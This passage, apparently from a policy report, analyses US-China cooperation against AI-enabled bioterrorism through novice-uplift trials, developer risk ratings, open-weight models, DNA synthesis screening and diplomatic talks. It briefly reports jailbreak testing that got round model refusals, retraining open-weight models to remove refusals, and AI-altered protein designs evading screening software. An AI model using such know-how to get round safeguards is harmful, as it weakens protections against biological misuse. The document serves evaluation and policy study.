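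The evidence that technical work built strategic trust is weak. American confidence in Moscow did grow in the late 1980s, but Gorbachev was doing much more than admitting scientists to a test site. He released dissidents, accepted inspections of missile bases, began pulling the army out of Afghanistan and announced a cut of 500,000 troops. Kydd uses Gorbachev's policies to illustrate his theory, and they fit it well. Giving up those troops would have seriously weakened a government planning to attack Western Europe, while letting Americans measure one nuclear test that it had announced in advance would have weakened it much less.

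## Tests of whether AI makes bioterrorism easier

Rival governments kept cooperating against smallpox and piracy, where they could see the danger in patients and hijacked ships. No biological attack is publicly known to have depended on an AI system, so officials in Washington and Beijing have to judge the danger of AI-enabled bioterrorism from experiments, tests of AI models and expert opinion.

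### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct experiment ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that resembled steps in laboratory work on viruses. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

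Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the main sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Chance could easily explain the difference, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the rates observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Someone who initially thought a doubling and no effect were equally likely should be about 60 percent sure that AI had no effect after learning only that the result was not statistically significant.

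Other results suggest a small benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 people. It also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers recorded. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made novices a quarter less likely to succeed or more than two and a half times as likely.

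A gain of 1.4 per task could matter more over a long project if the gains multiplied, but they did not seem to. If three tasks were independent, the combined gain would be about 2.7. The same model's estimate for the whole three-task sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lacked the knowledge to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, confidence in AI fell among those who used it and rose among those who could not.

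The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it does not show whether AI helps with either. The models ran without their developers' safety filters, which made the test more relevant to misuse. However, the models dated from mid-2025, and the newest major one, GPT-5, arrived only two weeks before the trial ended. The researchers warn against treating their estimate as a worst case, especially if developers connect models to tools that automate laboratory work.

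Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, presents the result as a baseline for later trials. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

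### Better answers on a computer

Novices gained much more from AI in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which used only computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, did longer tasks, usually one each. Scale Labs, one of the organisations involved, reports in its summary, *LLM Novice Uplift*, that novices with AI consistently beat those limited to internet search and outscored trained experts on several tests.

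The study's main result was a 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy. A sceptical newsletter, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose from 5 to 17 percent, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. Those percentages give a ratio of about 3.4, so the 4.16 figure probably compares odds. According to the newsletter, the results were also noisiest on the only task that really tested dangerous skills.

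*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the two studies the most rigorous attempts so far to ground the debate in evidence. The studies suggest that AI helped novices answer questions about biology much more than it helped them do laboratory work. The comparison is imperfect because the studies used different participants, tasks and measures of success.

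### What the developers' ratings rest on

AI companies have to choose safeguards before they release a model, usually without a trial of this kind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tightened its protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It called this a precaution because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that its best models would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons.

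OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did much the same in July 2025, when it first treated a product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. Under its rules, a model is High if it can give a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The internet group in the Cambridge trial had roughly those tools, so the trial is a fair check on the rating for models from around July 2025. The trial did not show that the danger was real, but OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence and was being cautious.

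Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a known weapon and use it, with a serious risk of catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2.

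That rating relies on an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, because Opus 5.5 performed much like it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 judges in its summary that the model has CB-1 capabilities. It later says that it is hard to know with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, and that the company has "conservatively treated" earlier models as if they did. In practice, a CB-1 rating therefore means that the company cannot rule out the danger and has chosen safeguards as if it were real.

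The rating is based on specialists' assessments and automated tests. Specialists worked with a version of Mythos 5.1 that had its safety training removed, then scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a third chemist gave it 0, and nobody gave it 4.

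In another exercise, five teams that each paired a biologist with an AI specialist planned a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from teams with a plant disease specialist. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without the AI model, but every team had the model, so the exercise could not test that opinion.

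Automated tests gave more dramatic results. On a set of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. But high scores may not mean that a model helps novices. Models were already beating experts on biology tests in 2025, when the novices in Cambridge got no clear benefit from using the models. Anthropic plans to retire one of its biological tests because it doubts that a good score means a design would work.

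Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 because the model rarely produced new ideas, had poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only experts would catch. In *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of its card for the previous generation, Anthropic calls the same decision about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and says that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic can also change the threshold, and the contents of its August *Risk Report* (2026) list an update to the definition for novel weapons.

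Outside reviewers want a firmer basis for these decisions. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, involve more people in its human-run evaluations and commission independent risk assessments. A company that rates its own products may be tempted to understate a danger to avoid limits on sales, or to overstate it to make its model seem powerful.

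Anthropic's actions may therefore be better evidence of its beliefs than its ratings. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's Biology Safeguards*, it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which must have annoyed paying customers. But it was not consistently careful. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover the contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026.

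Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven areas. The Florida radio station WDBO reported that one request to a model involved making a virus more harmful. A request shows interest, but not whether the person meant harm or could have carried out the work.

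### Chinese frameworks and refusal tests

Chinese institutions have described the danger in similar terms. In September 2024 TC260, the government's standards committee for cybersecurity, published an AI safety framework warning that AI could greatly reduce what non-experts need to know to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The second version, published a year later, warned that extremists and terrorists might acquire such knowledge. The framework is non-binding guidance for companies and regulators.

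Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a more detailed framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for unacceptable risks. When the laboratory tested leading Chinese and Western models, none crossed a red line. But its researchers could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks, and they called for more detailed study. Anthropic had reached much the same position about its own models two months earlier.

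That agreement matters because American companies produced most of the other evidence, which officials in Beijing could dismiss as an excuse to restrict Chinese competitors. But the Shanghai researchers tested models, not people, and no Chinese institution is known to have published a laboratory trial with novices.

Tests of Chinese models' safeguards have come mostly from their American rivals. In February 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had done worse than any other his company had tested at withholding rare information about biological weapons, though he did not think such models were dangerous yet. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around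 refusals, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Those requests covered many kinds of harm, so the figures do not measure biological safeguards alone.

Concordia AI also compared Chinese and foreign models in late 2025 and found that they differed widely in how often they refused harmful biological requests. Poor results from Chinese models probably reflect priorities more than ability, because Chinese companies already have to block separatist content and their engineers know how to train a model to refuse.

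### How far open-weight models trail

Refusals offer little protection in an open-weight model, because users can retrain it to drop them. In August 2025, before OpenAI released an open-weight model, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its High capability level. This is a better test of an open-weight model than counting refusals, though OpenAI was judging its own release.

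The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier it had put the gap at about a year. Both estimates concern general ability, and the gap in biology could be wider if developers keep sensitive material out of the training data. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

If open-weight models lag closed ones by a year, those of October 2026 would resemble the closed models of October 2025, which were only slightly newer than those in the Cambridge trial. If the lag is three months, they would resemble closed models from July 2026, which no published trial has tested on novices. The trial's results may therefore apply better to models that anyone can now download than to the newest closed ones. On either estimate, safeguards at American companies delay access to a given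 level of ability by at most a year, unless the makers of open-weight models adopt safeguards that are hard to remove.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Only a trial with a comparison group can show that AI caused someone to succeed, but trials are slow. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, and by then the companies had released newer models. Automated tests are quick enough to repeat on every model, but they measure answers instead of laboratory work. Experts can consider a whole plan, including steps that no ethical trial could include, but expert panels are small and their members disagree, as the chemists did about Mythos 5.1. A second trial with 2026 models would be especially valuable because it would show whether higher test scores lead to more success in the laboratory.

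The evidence so far justifies precautions, because the danger might be serious, but it does not show that a novice with a chatbot can carry out an attack. The test of shared fear used for the historical cases is whether governments spent money on protection or made new rules. By that test, the United States and China would both get "partly" at most. The United States pays for a centre that tests AI models. China has a framework that lists the danger, but companies are free to ignore it.

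The danger may also grow first among people who are already skilled. Anthropic's testers found that users who knew enough to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, which fits the novices' difficulties in Cambridge. *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers should worry more about help for experts because it matters more and will come sooner.

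If AI helps experts, governments may find it harder to treat the problem as a common threat. A skilled attacker may work for a state rather than a terrorist group. Anthropic cites a 2026 American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, which could also use AI. Washington and Beijing could therefore come to worry about each other's laboratories as well as about terrorists.

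## How preventing AI-enabled bioterrorism differs from securing nuclear material

Advocates of US-China cooperation against AI misuse often start from nuclear security, the field in which rivals have worked longest to keep dangerous things from terrorists. In the Brookings essays, Zheng attributes the nuclear record to governments' tight control of critical materials, treaties and export rules that made each state responsible for the companies and people inside its borders, and the major powers' agreement that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Much of that agreement exists for biological weapons too, but controlling the materials is a different problem.

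### Copies leave no gap in the inventory

Highly enriched uranium for a bomb comes only from large, expensive plants. Guards can weigh it, seal it and notice when some is missing. Governments can also get rid of it permanently, as Project Sapphire did in Kazakhstan.

An AI model's weights, the numbers a developer sets during training that determine what the model does, are a computer file. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Once copies have spread, nobody can retrieve them all.

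Suppose that each organisation holding a file has a 1 percent chance (an invented figure) of losing a copy in any year. The chance that at least one of them loses a copy is then about 5 percent with five holders and about 63 percent with 100. The same arithmetic applies to nuclear sites, but a thief there gets only what was stored at that site, while one copied file can serve any number of people.

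Living samples are harder to secure than uranium but easier than files. A laboratory can lock them up, but because they multiply, weighing them does not reveal a theft as it does with uranium.

Joint work on AI models therefore has to happen mostly before release. The two governments could agree on tests that a model must pass before its developer publishes the weights. Such a rule would be expensive for companies whose business depends on open models, many of which are Chinese. Qi, another Brookings contributor, writes that cooperation must be compatible with economic development and should target clearly defined high-risk uses instead of limiting the spread of AI in general.

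### Private companies hold the models

The United States could sign an agreement on securing nuclear material in Russia with the ministries that owned the warheads and uranium. The US and Chinese governments don't own the leading AI models, so each can promise only what its laws let it demand of the companies that do. American companies can challenge such demands in court.

The rivalry also affects some of the companies directly. In June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 organisations to its list of "Chinese military companies", according to The Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). They included Alibaba and Baidu, which develop AI models, and WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for American drug companies. WuXi AppTec denied military ties and sued, and the Pentagon removed it from the list after a judge issued a preliminary injunction in August. The listing restricts Pentagon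 contracts and does not forbid conversations about safety, but an American company that warned Alibaba about a safety flaw might have to explain itself to Congress.

Private ownership has advantages too. In 2009, competing companies that make DNA to order formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check customers' orders against a shared database of controlled pathogens. They began doing this before any government required it.

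### What a safety method gives away

A fence reveals very little about what is behind it, and American engineers could likewise show Chinese colleagues how alarms and ledgers work together without revealing anything about a warhead. Other nuclear safety devices were more sensitive, and Washington turned down a Chinese request for help with the coded locks on nuclear weapons.

AI safeguards also vary in how much a developer reveals by sharing them. A developer can put a filter in front of a model to block dangerous questions, and explaining the filter discloses little about the model. Training the model to refuse such questions uses many of the same techniques as the rest of its training, so a full explanation would help a competitor build better models. Testing for dangerous abilities may be the most revealing. Anthropic's specialists tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without its safety training,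 and no company would willingly give a rival country's institute a version like that. This ranking is a judgement based on how the methods work, since nobody seems to have measured what a rival learned from any of them.

The Americans would also give away more in a full exchange of test methods and models. American testers can already download and retrain the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish, but Chinese testers have no such access to closed American models. Grieco's theory therefore predicts that the Americans would refuse.

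Telling a rival about a weakness is also risky because the rival can use the information to attack your system as well as to fix its own. Nuclear security had this problem too, but a Russian site with a broken alarm was thousands of miles from anyone in America who might exploit it, whereas anyone with an internet connection can exploit a weakness in a public AI model.

### Buildings that look like any other

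O'Hanlon's comparison with missile silos matters most for inspections, because satellites can find a silo but cannot tell whether a small laboratory is making a vaccine or a weapon. His point applies less well to training the largest AI models, which takes computing clusters large enough to find. Chan notes that the most powerful clusters are concentrated in the United States and China. But running a finished model takes much less equipment than training it.

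Governments would therefore have to watch people and purchases more than buildings. O'Hanlon suggests screening those who seek advanced tools for making DNA, along with "societal verification" of leading scientists, which usually means relying on colleagues and the public to notice and report forbidden work. The Soviet record is discouraging, because the germ weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet nearly two decades passed between Moscow's signing of the treaty that banned it and the first defection by a senior insider. A terrorist cell would have far fewer people who could report it.

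Physical guards and locks also go out of date more slowly than software. In October 2025 researchers reported that some protein designs altered by AI could get past the programs that DNA suppliers use to check orders, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The tests were done on computers, and the researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous. The screening companies issued fixes before the study appeared. A joint programme would need such quiet repairs all the time, so it would resemble the maintenance that Americans worried about in Russia more than building fences.

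### The Biological Weapons Convention

The main treaty on biological weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, offers little help with any of this. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, and China joined in 1984. It bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring germs and toxins as weapons, but lets them keep the kinds and amounts needed for medicine, protection and other peaceful work. A vaccine institute and a weapons institute could hold the same organism, so whether a state is breaking the treaty often depends on what it intends.

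The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members share information voluntarily and consult each other about suspected violations. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and can report a state to the Security Council. The body that polices the ban on chemical weapons can send inspectors at short notice to a member state, which may not refuse them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the convention with other security agreements and concludes that the lack of verification has undermined the treaty, citing its failure to detect the Soviet biological weapons programme.

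The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, partly because the Soviet Union resisted them and partly because many Western officials thought germs made poor military weapons. From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would have required members to declare relevant facilities and accept visits to them. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories.

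Both American objections had some merit. Suppose that one laboratory in every 1,000 is making weapons, and that inspectors would suspect 90 percent of guilty laboratories and 5 percent of innocent ones (the figures are invented). If they inspected 1,000 laboratories, they would suspect about 50 innocent ones, and a suspected laboratory would have only about a 2 percent chance of being guilty. They would also have visited about 950 others, any of which might have had valuable secrets.

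Outside oversight is easier when there are few places to watch. The WHO oversees research on live smallpox virus at the two official laboratories in the United States and Russia, according to Think Global Health's *Smallpox Biosecurity in a New Era of Technology*. The article warns that newer technology could let smallpox re-emerge from outside secure laboratories, which would make that oversight less useful.

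The convention was written mainly to restrain governments. In 2004 the Security Council, with American and Chinese votes, adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. Each state decides what those laws should be. Washington and Beijing could use the resolution as common legal ground without reopening the argument over inspecting each other's laboratories.

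### Accusations about each other's laboratories

The US and Chinese governments have accused each other of dangerous biological work for decades. In 1952 China and North Korea alleged that American aircraft had dropped infected insects during the Korean War. Soviet documents that became public in 1998 indicate that the evidence was fabricated, but China has never withdrawn the charge. In its yearly reports on arms control compliance, the US State Department has questioned whether China fully dismantled an earlier biological weapons programme, which China denies ever having had.

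COVID-19 made this much worse. In March 2020 Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, suggested the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. Within weeks Pompeo claimed there was strong evidence it had come from a Wuhan laboratory. American intelligence agencies later disagreed about whether the outbreak began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident, but in 2021 they judged that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon.

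American suspicion has more recently extended to trade and legislation. On 22 October 2026 Representative Sheri Biggs introduced a bill that would require the defence secretary to plan for threats from foreign adversaries' biotechnology, including their development of biological agents, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Bills Targeting Chinese Technology In U.S. Defense Systems Would Address Biotechnology* (2026). The Homeland Security Newswire commentary *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* complains that Chinese nationals at American universities have brought in illicit biological materials. It also notes that the Defense Department itself shipped live anthrax to laboratories in several states and other countries for years.

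Denials do little to settle such charges, because guilty and innocent governments both make them. When anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later found that the victims had been along a line downwind of a military plant. The American suspicions about Sverdlovsk were right, and the Soviet story that the United States had created AIDS was false, but the accused government denied the charge in both cases.

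Accusations of this kind make officials reluctant to share data on outbreaks or dangerous samples, because the other side could quote the data in its next accusation. Officials also expect trouble at home if they are seen helping a laboratory that their own government has called a threat, as American scientists found after the Cox Report. Nuclear theft was easier to discuss, since neither government denied having nuclear weapons.

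These accusations would do the most damage after an unexplained outbreak, when investigators need samples and records quickly. Joint work that does not require access to the other side's laboratories is less vulnerable to them.

### What carries over

AI-enabled bioterrorism still resembles nuclear theft in three ways that matter for cooperation. Safety depends heavily on the least protected place, both governments fear third parties, and an attacker needs physical things as well as knowledge.

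Chan's version of the weakest-link problem is "safety arbitrage", in which people look for the least restrictive AI system in either country. DNA suppliers pose the same problem. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without announcing it. Many of the others are in poorer countries whose governments have not yet considered the question, so Zakaria and colleagues do not attribute the gap mainly to opposition. That is encouraging, because such governments are easier to persuade than ones with a reason to refuse.

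The United States and China both fear AI-enabled bioterrorism, but not equally. Chinese standards bodies and American companies describe the danger in similar terms. The test of shared fear is whether a government has spent money or changed its rules, and the United States now has a stronger case for passing it because of its November 2026 rule on DNA purchases. China has no known equivalent.

Nuclear and biological weapons both require physical materials, and this is the similarity that governments can use most directly. An AI model can only give advice, so somebody still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work. Nuclear security focused on uranium and plutonium because a bomb can't be made without them. No single material is as essential to biological weapons, but made-to-order DNA comes closest, and the companies that sell it can refuse orders.

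### How synthesis screening works

Researchers order DNA and RNA online for ordinary work on medicines, crops and vaccines. Synthesis screening adds a check before the order ships. Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025), in *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening*, a study from Tianjin University, describe the American version in three steps:

1. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
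2. If there is a match, or if the customer wants a machine that makes DNA, the supplier checks who the customer is, what the order is for and whether the customer's institution has approved the work.
3. If doubts remain, staff investigate further. They then either release the order or hold it and report it to the authorities.

The system produces many false alarms, which people have to review, because some harmless genes resemble those on the list. It is also limited by its database, which can contain only sequences that somebody has already recognised as dangerous. Wang, Sun and Zhang conclude that screening has to work alongside other controls. The American biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall also calls screening only one of many tools, and asks for more spending on vaccines and hospitals, in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang Fang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the November rule.

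### Who has to screen

American screening began as voluntary guidance in 2010. A framework issued in 2024 made it a condition of federal research funding, but suppliers could simply declare that they complied. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The replacement, published on 5 November 2026, was 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

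Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must now buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. These suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory. They must also check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New machines must not run any job that verified software has not approved. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

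The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and other customers may screen everyone, but they don't have to. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills into a law covering every supplier. NIST's new duties depend on funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University told reporters he was unsure the money would arrive.

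Wang, Sun and Zhang wrote in September 2025 that no Chinese national law explicitly required suppliers to screen customers and orders, and no later Chinese rule is publicly known. China's Biosecurity Law does make organisations that work on biotechnology responsible for identifying risks, and it requires the state to trace important equipment and special biological materials. The three scholars argue that screening would be a good way to meet those duties. Until Beijing requires it, screening in China depends on what each supplier chooses to do and what its foreign customers demand.

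One proposal is for China to build its own DNA-screening system instead of adopting an American one. Screening software that follows American guidance checks customers against American export control lists, so a Chinese supplier that used it would in effect enforce American sanctions on Chinese laboratories. Records of who ordered which DNA also show what a country's scientists are working on, and it is unclear under Chinese rules whether such records need a security review before they go abroad.

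Members of Congress share that concern. Bills introduced in September 2026 would have the government protect genetic data systems as critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*. A single American–Chinese screening platform is therefore unlikely, but two separate systems that recognise the same dangerous sequences would provide most of the benefit.

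### Why a gap in one country exposes the other

DNA companies in the United States, China and Europe ship across borders, so a buyer can order from a careless supplier abroad. A pathogen made in one country can also infect people in another. The American rule does not cover a factory in China that sells to customers in a third country, and a strict Chinese rule would not cover an American supplier with only private customers. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argues that a patchwork of rules in different American states would be "easy to route around". Rules that differ between countries have the same weakness.

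Screening differs from guarding plutonium in that a company can make money by skipping the checks. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, describes the resulting collective action problem. Careful companies spend time and money on screening, while competitors that skip it can sell more cheaply and deliver faster.

In the earlier example of guarding dangerous material, each country spends 1 unit and comes out 3 ahead if both do so, while a country that shirks gets nothing. Suppose the shirking country's companies also take sales worth *s* from the other country's companies. The country then gains more by shirking only when *s* is above 3. In Grieco's formula, a concern for relative gains lowers that threshold, because the rival loses both its 1 unit and the sales. With a *k* of 0.5, shirking is worthwhile once *s*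 is above 1.25. Screening is cheap compared with the harm it might prevent, so *s* is probably small, but a rivalry over biotechnology makes even modest sales more tempting.

American buying power may extend nucleic acid synthesis screening to some foreign suppliers without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that if suppliers had to screen to sell in the United States, many would adopt screening worldwide. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, expects these suppliers to include Chinese companies that want American customers.

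Other American policies would weaken that influence. The White House budget office was due to name its first "biotechnology companies of concern" under the BIOSECURE Act by 18 December 2026. In October the Treasury proposed banning some American investment in Chinese biotechnology. A Chinese supplier that cannot sell to Americans has no reason to follow American screening rules. Washington lost influence over nuclear exports in the same way, once it stopped offering China the trade that had encouraged better controls.

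Checking whether a company screens its orders is also much easier than checking what a laboratory intends. NIST plans to test suppliers and their software, so it can find a weak supplier without entering a laboratory. A neutral body trusted by both governments could test Chinese and American suppliers in the same way. That would give each government some evidence of the other's effort, which the Americans never had for China's military nuclear stocks.

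### What the two sides could exchange

Rivals are most likely to exchange guard practices, screening lists, test results and threat reports. They could share each in a form that reveals little or in one that reveals much more. The table scores both forms from 1 to 5 for benefit to each side and for leakage, meaning what the rival learns that could help its companies or armed forces. The scores are rough judgements from the perspective of the side that gives away more.

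In Grieco's formula, *V* is the benefit, and the rival's gain *W* is the benefit plus the leakage. The exchange is therefore worthwhile as long as *k* is less than the benefit divided by the leakage.

| What they would exchange | Benefit | Leakage | Worthwhile if *k* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening lists: names of pathogens and toxins | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Guard practices at biological laboratories | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
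| Test results: whether a model passed an agreed test | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Threat reports: patterns of misuse, without names | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Screening lists: full databases of sequences | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Test results: full methods, questions and answers | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Threat reports: suspects' names and the evidence | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Guard practices for model weights | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

A government with a *k* of 1 gives the gap between the two sides as much weight as its own gain. It would accept the first five exchanges and refuse the last three.

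Pathogen names are the best option because both countries already publish lists of the pathogens they control. Agreeing on a common list would reveal almost nothing, and suppliers in both countries could then stop the same orders. A full database of sequences gives more protection, but it also reveals which less obvious sequences a government's experts consider dangerous, and a secret weapons programme could use that knowledge.

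Guarding model weights comes last because the likely thief is now a potential partner. Americans could teach Russians to protect plutonium without being suspected of wanting to steal it. American AI companies regard Chinese state hackers as a main threat to their models, so describing their defences to China in detail would inform the people they are defending against.

Threat reports may be the most useful exchange still politically possible. Chan proposes sharing the kinds of misuse that companies see, examples of requests and answers, and the individuals or groups involved. Anthropic already publishes misuse reports that anyone in China can read, so the risk of leaking information through general descriptions is evidently tolerable. Sharing names is harder because Beijing might use them against peaceful dissidents, as it could with counterterrorism intelligence.

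Sharing only a pass or fail result scores just 2 for benefit because the other side cannot check it, and a company might have chosen an easy version of the test. If outside testers trusted by both governments ran the test, the benefit might rise to 3 while the leakage stayed at 1. American engineers built the Los Alamos device, which gave yes-or-no answers about plutonium, to solve a similar problem.

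The scores are based on the assumption that one side gives away more than the other. If two governments swapped databases of about equal quality, the leakage would cancel out and even a very suspicious government could accept the trade. But each would have to believe that the other had handed over its whole database, which neither could easily prove.

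## The present US–China talks on AI misuse

The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI occasionally since 2024, and both have published their agreement to keep talking and to set up a channel for AI incidents. American officials have claimed more than this in speeches and interviews. Neither government has announced a plan to exchange pathogen lists, test results or reports of biological misuse.

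### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Afterwards the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Neither government mentioned biological weapons. In the Brookings essays, Zheng Lefeng blames the lack of results on different views of the threat, different policies and the change of government in Washington. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a step Zheng calls largely symbolic.

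AI came up again when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to stop non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that he wanted to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Semafor. This is the clearest either government has been in describing the talks as cooperation against a common threat.

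The written record of the summit contains less about AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft, beef and rare earths but not AI. *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) also omits AI, though it names public health as a field for more exchanges. Four days later, a spokesman for Wang's ministry said that the leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of developing and governing AI and did not mention terrorists. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) says that both countries worry about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, but that is the newspaper's own description.

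Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first round in September, during trade talks in New York, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments published nearly identical statements on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in November and a channel for AI incidents. The American version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), differs mainly in calling the technology "super intelligence". Neither government mentioned non-state actors or biology. Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for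 AI incidents* (2026).

In May the stated concern was terrorists, but by November Bessent was describing a different purpose for the dialogue. In a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Preventing misunderstanding is a sensible aim, but it concerns what the two governments might do to each other.

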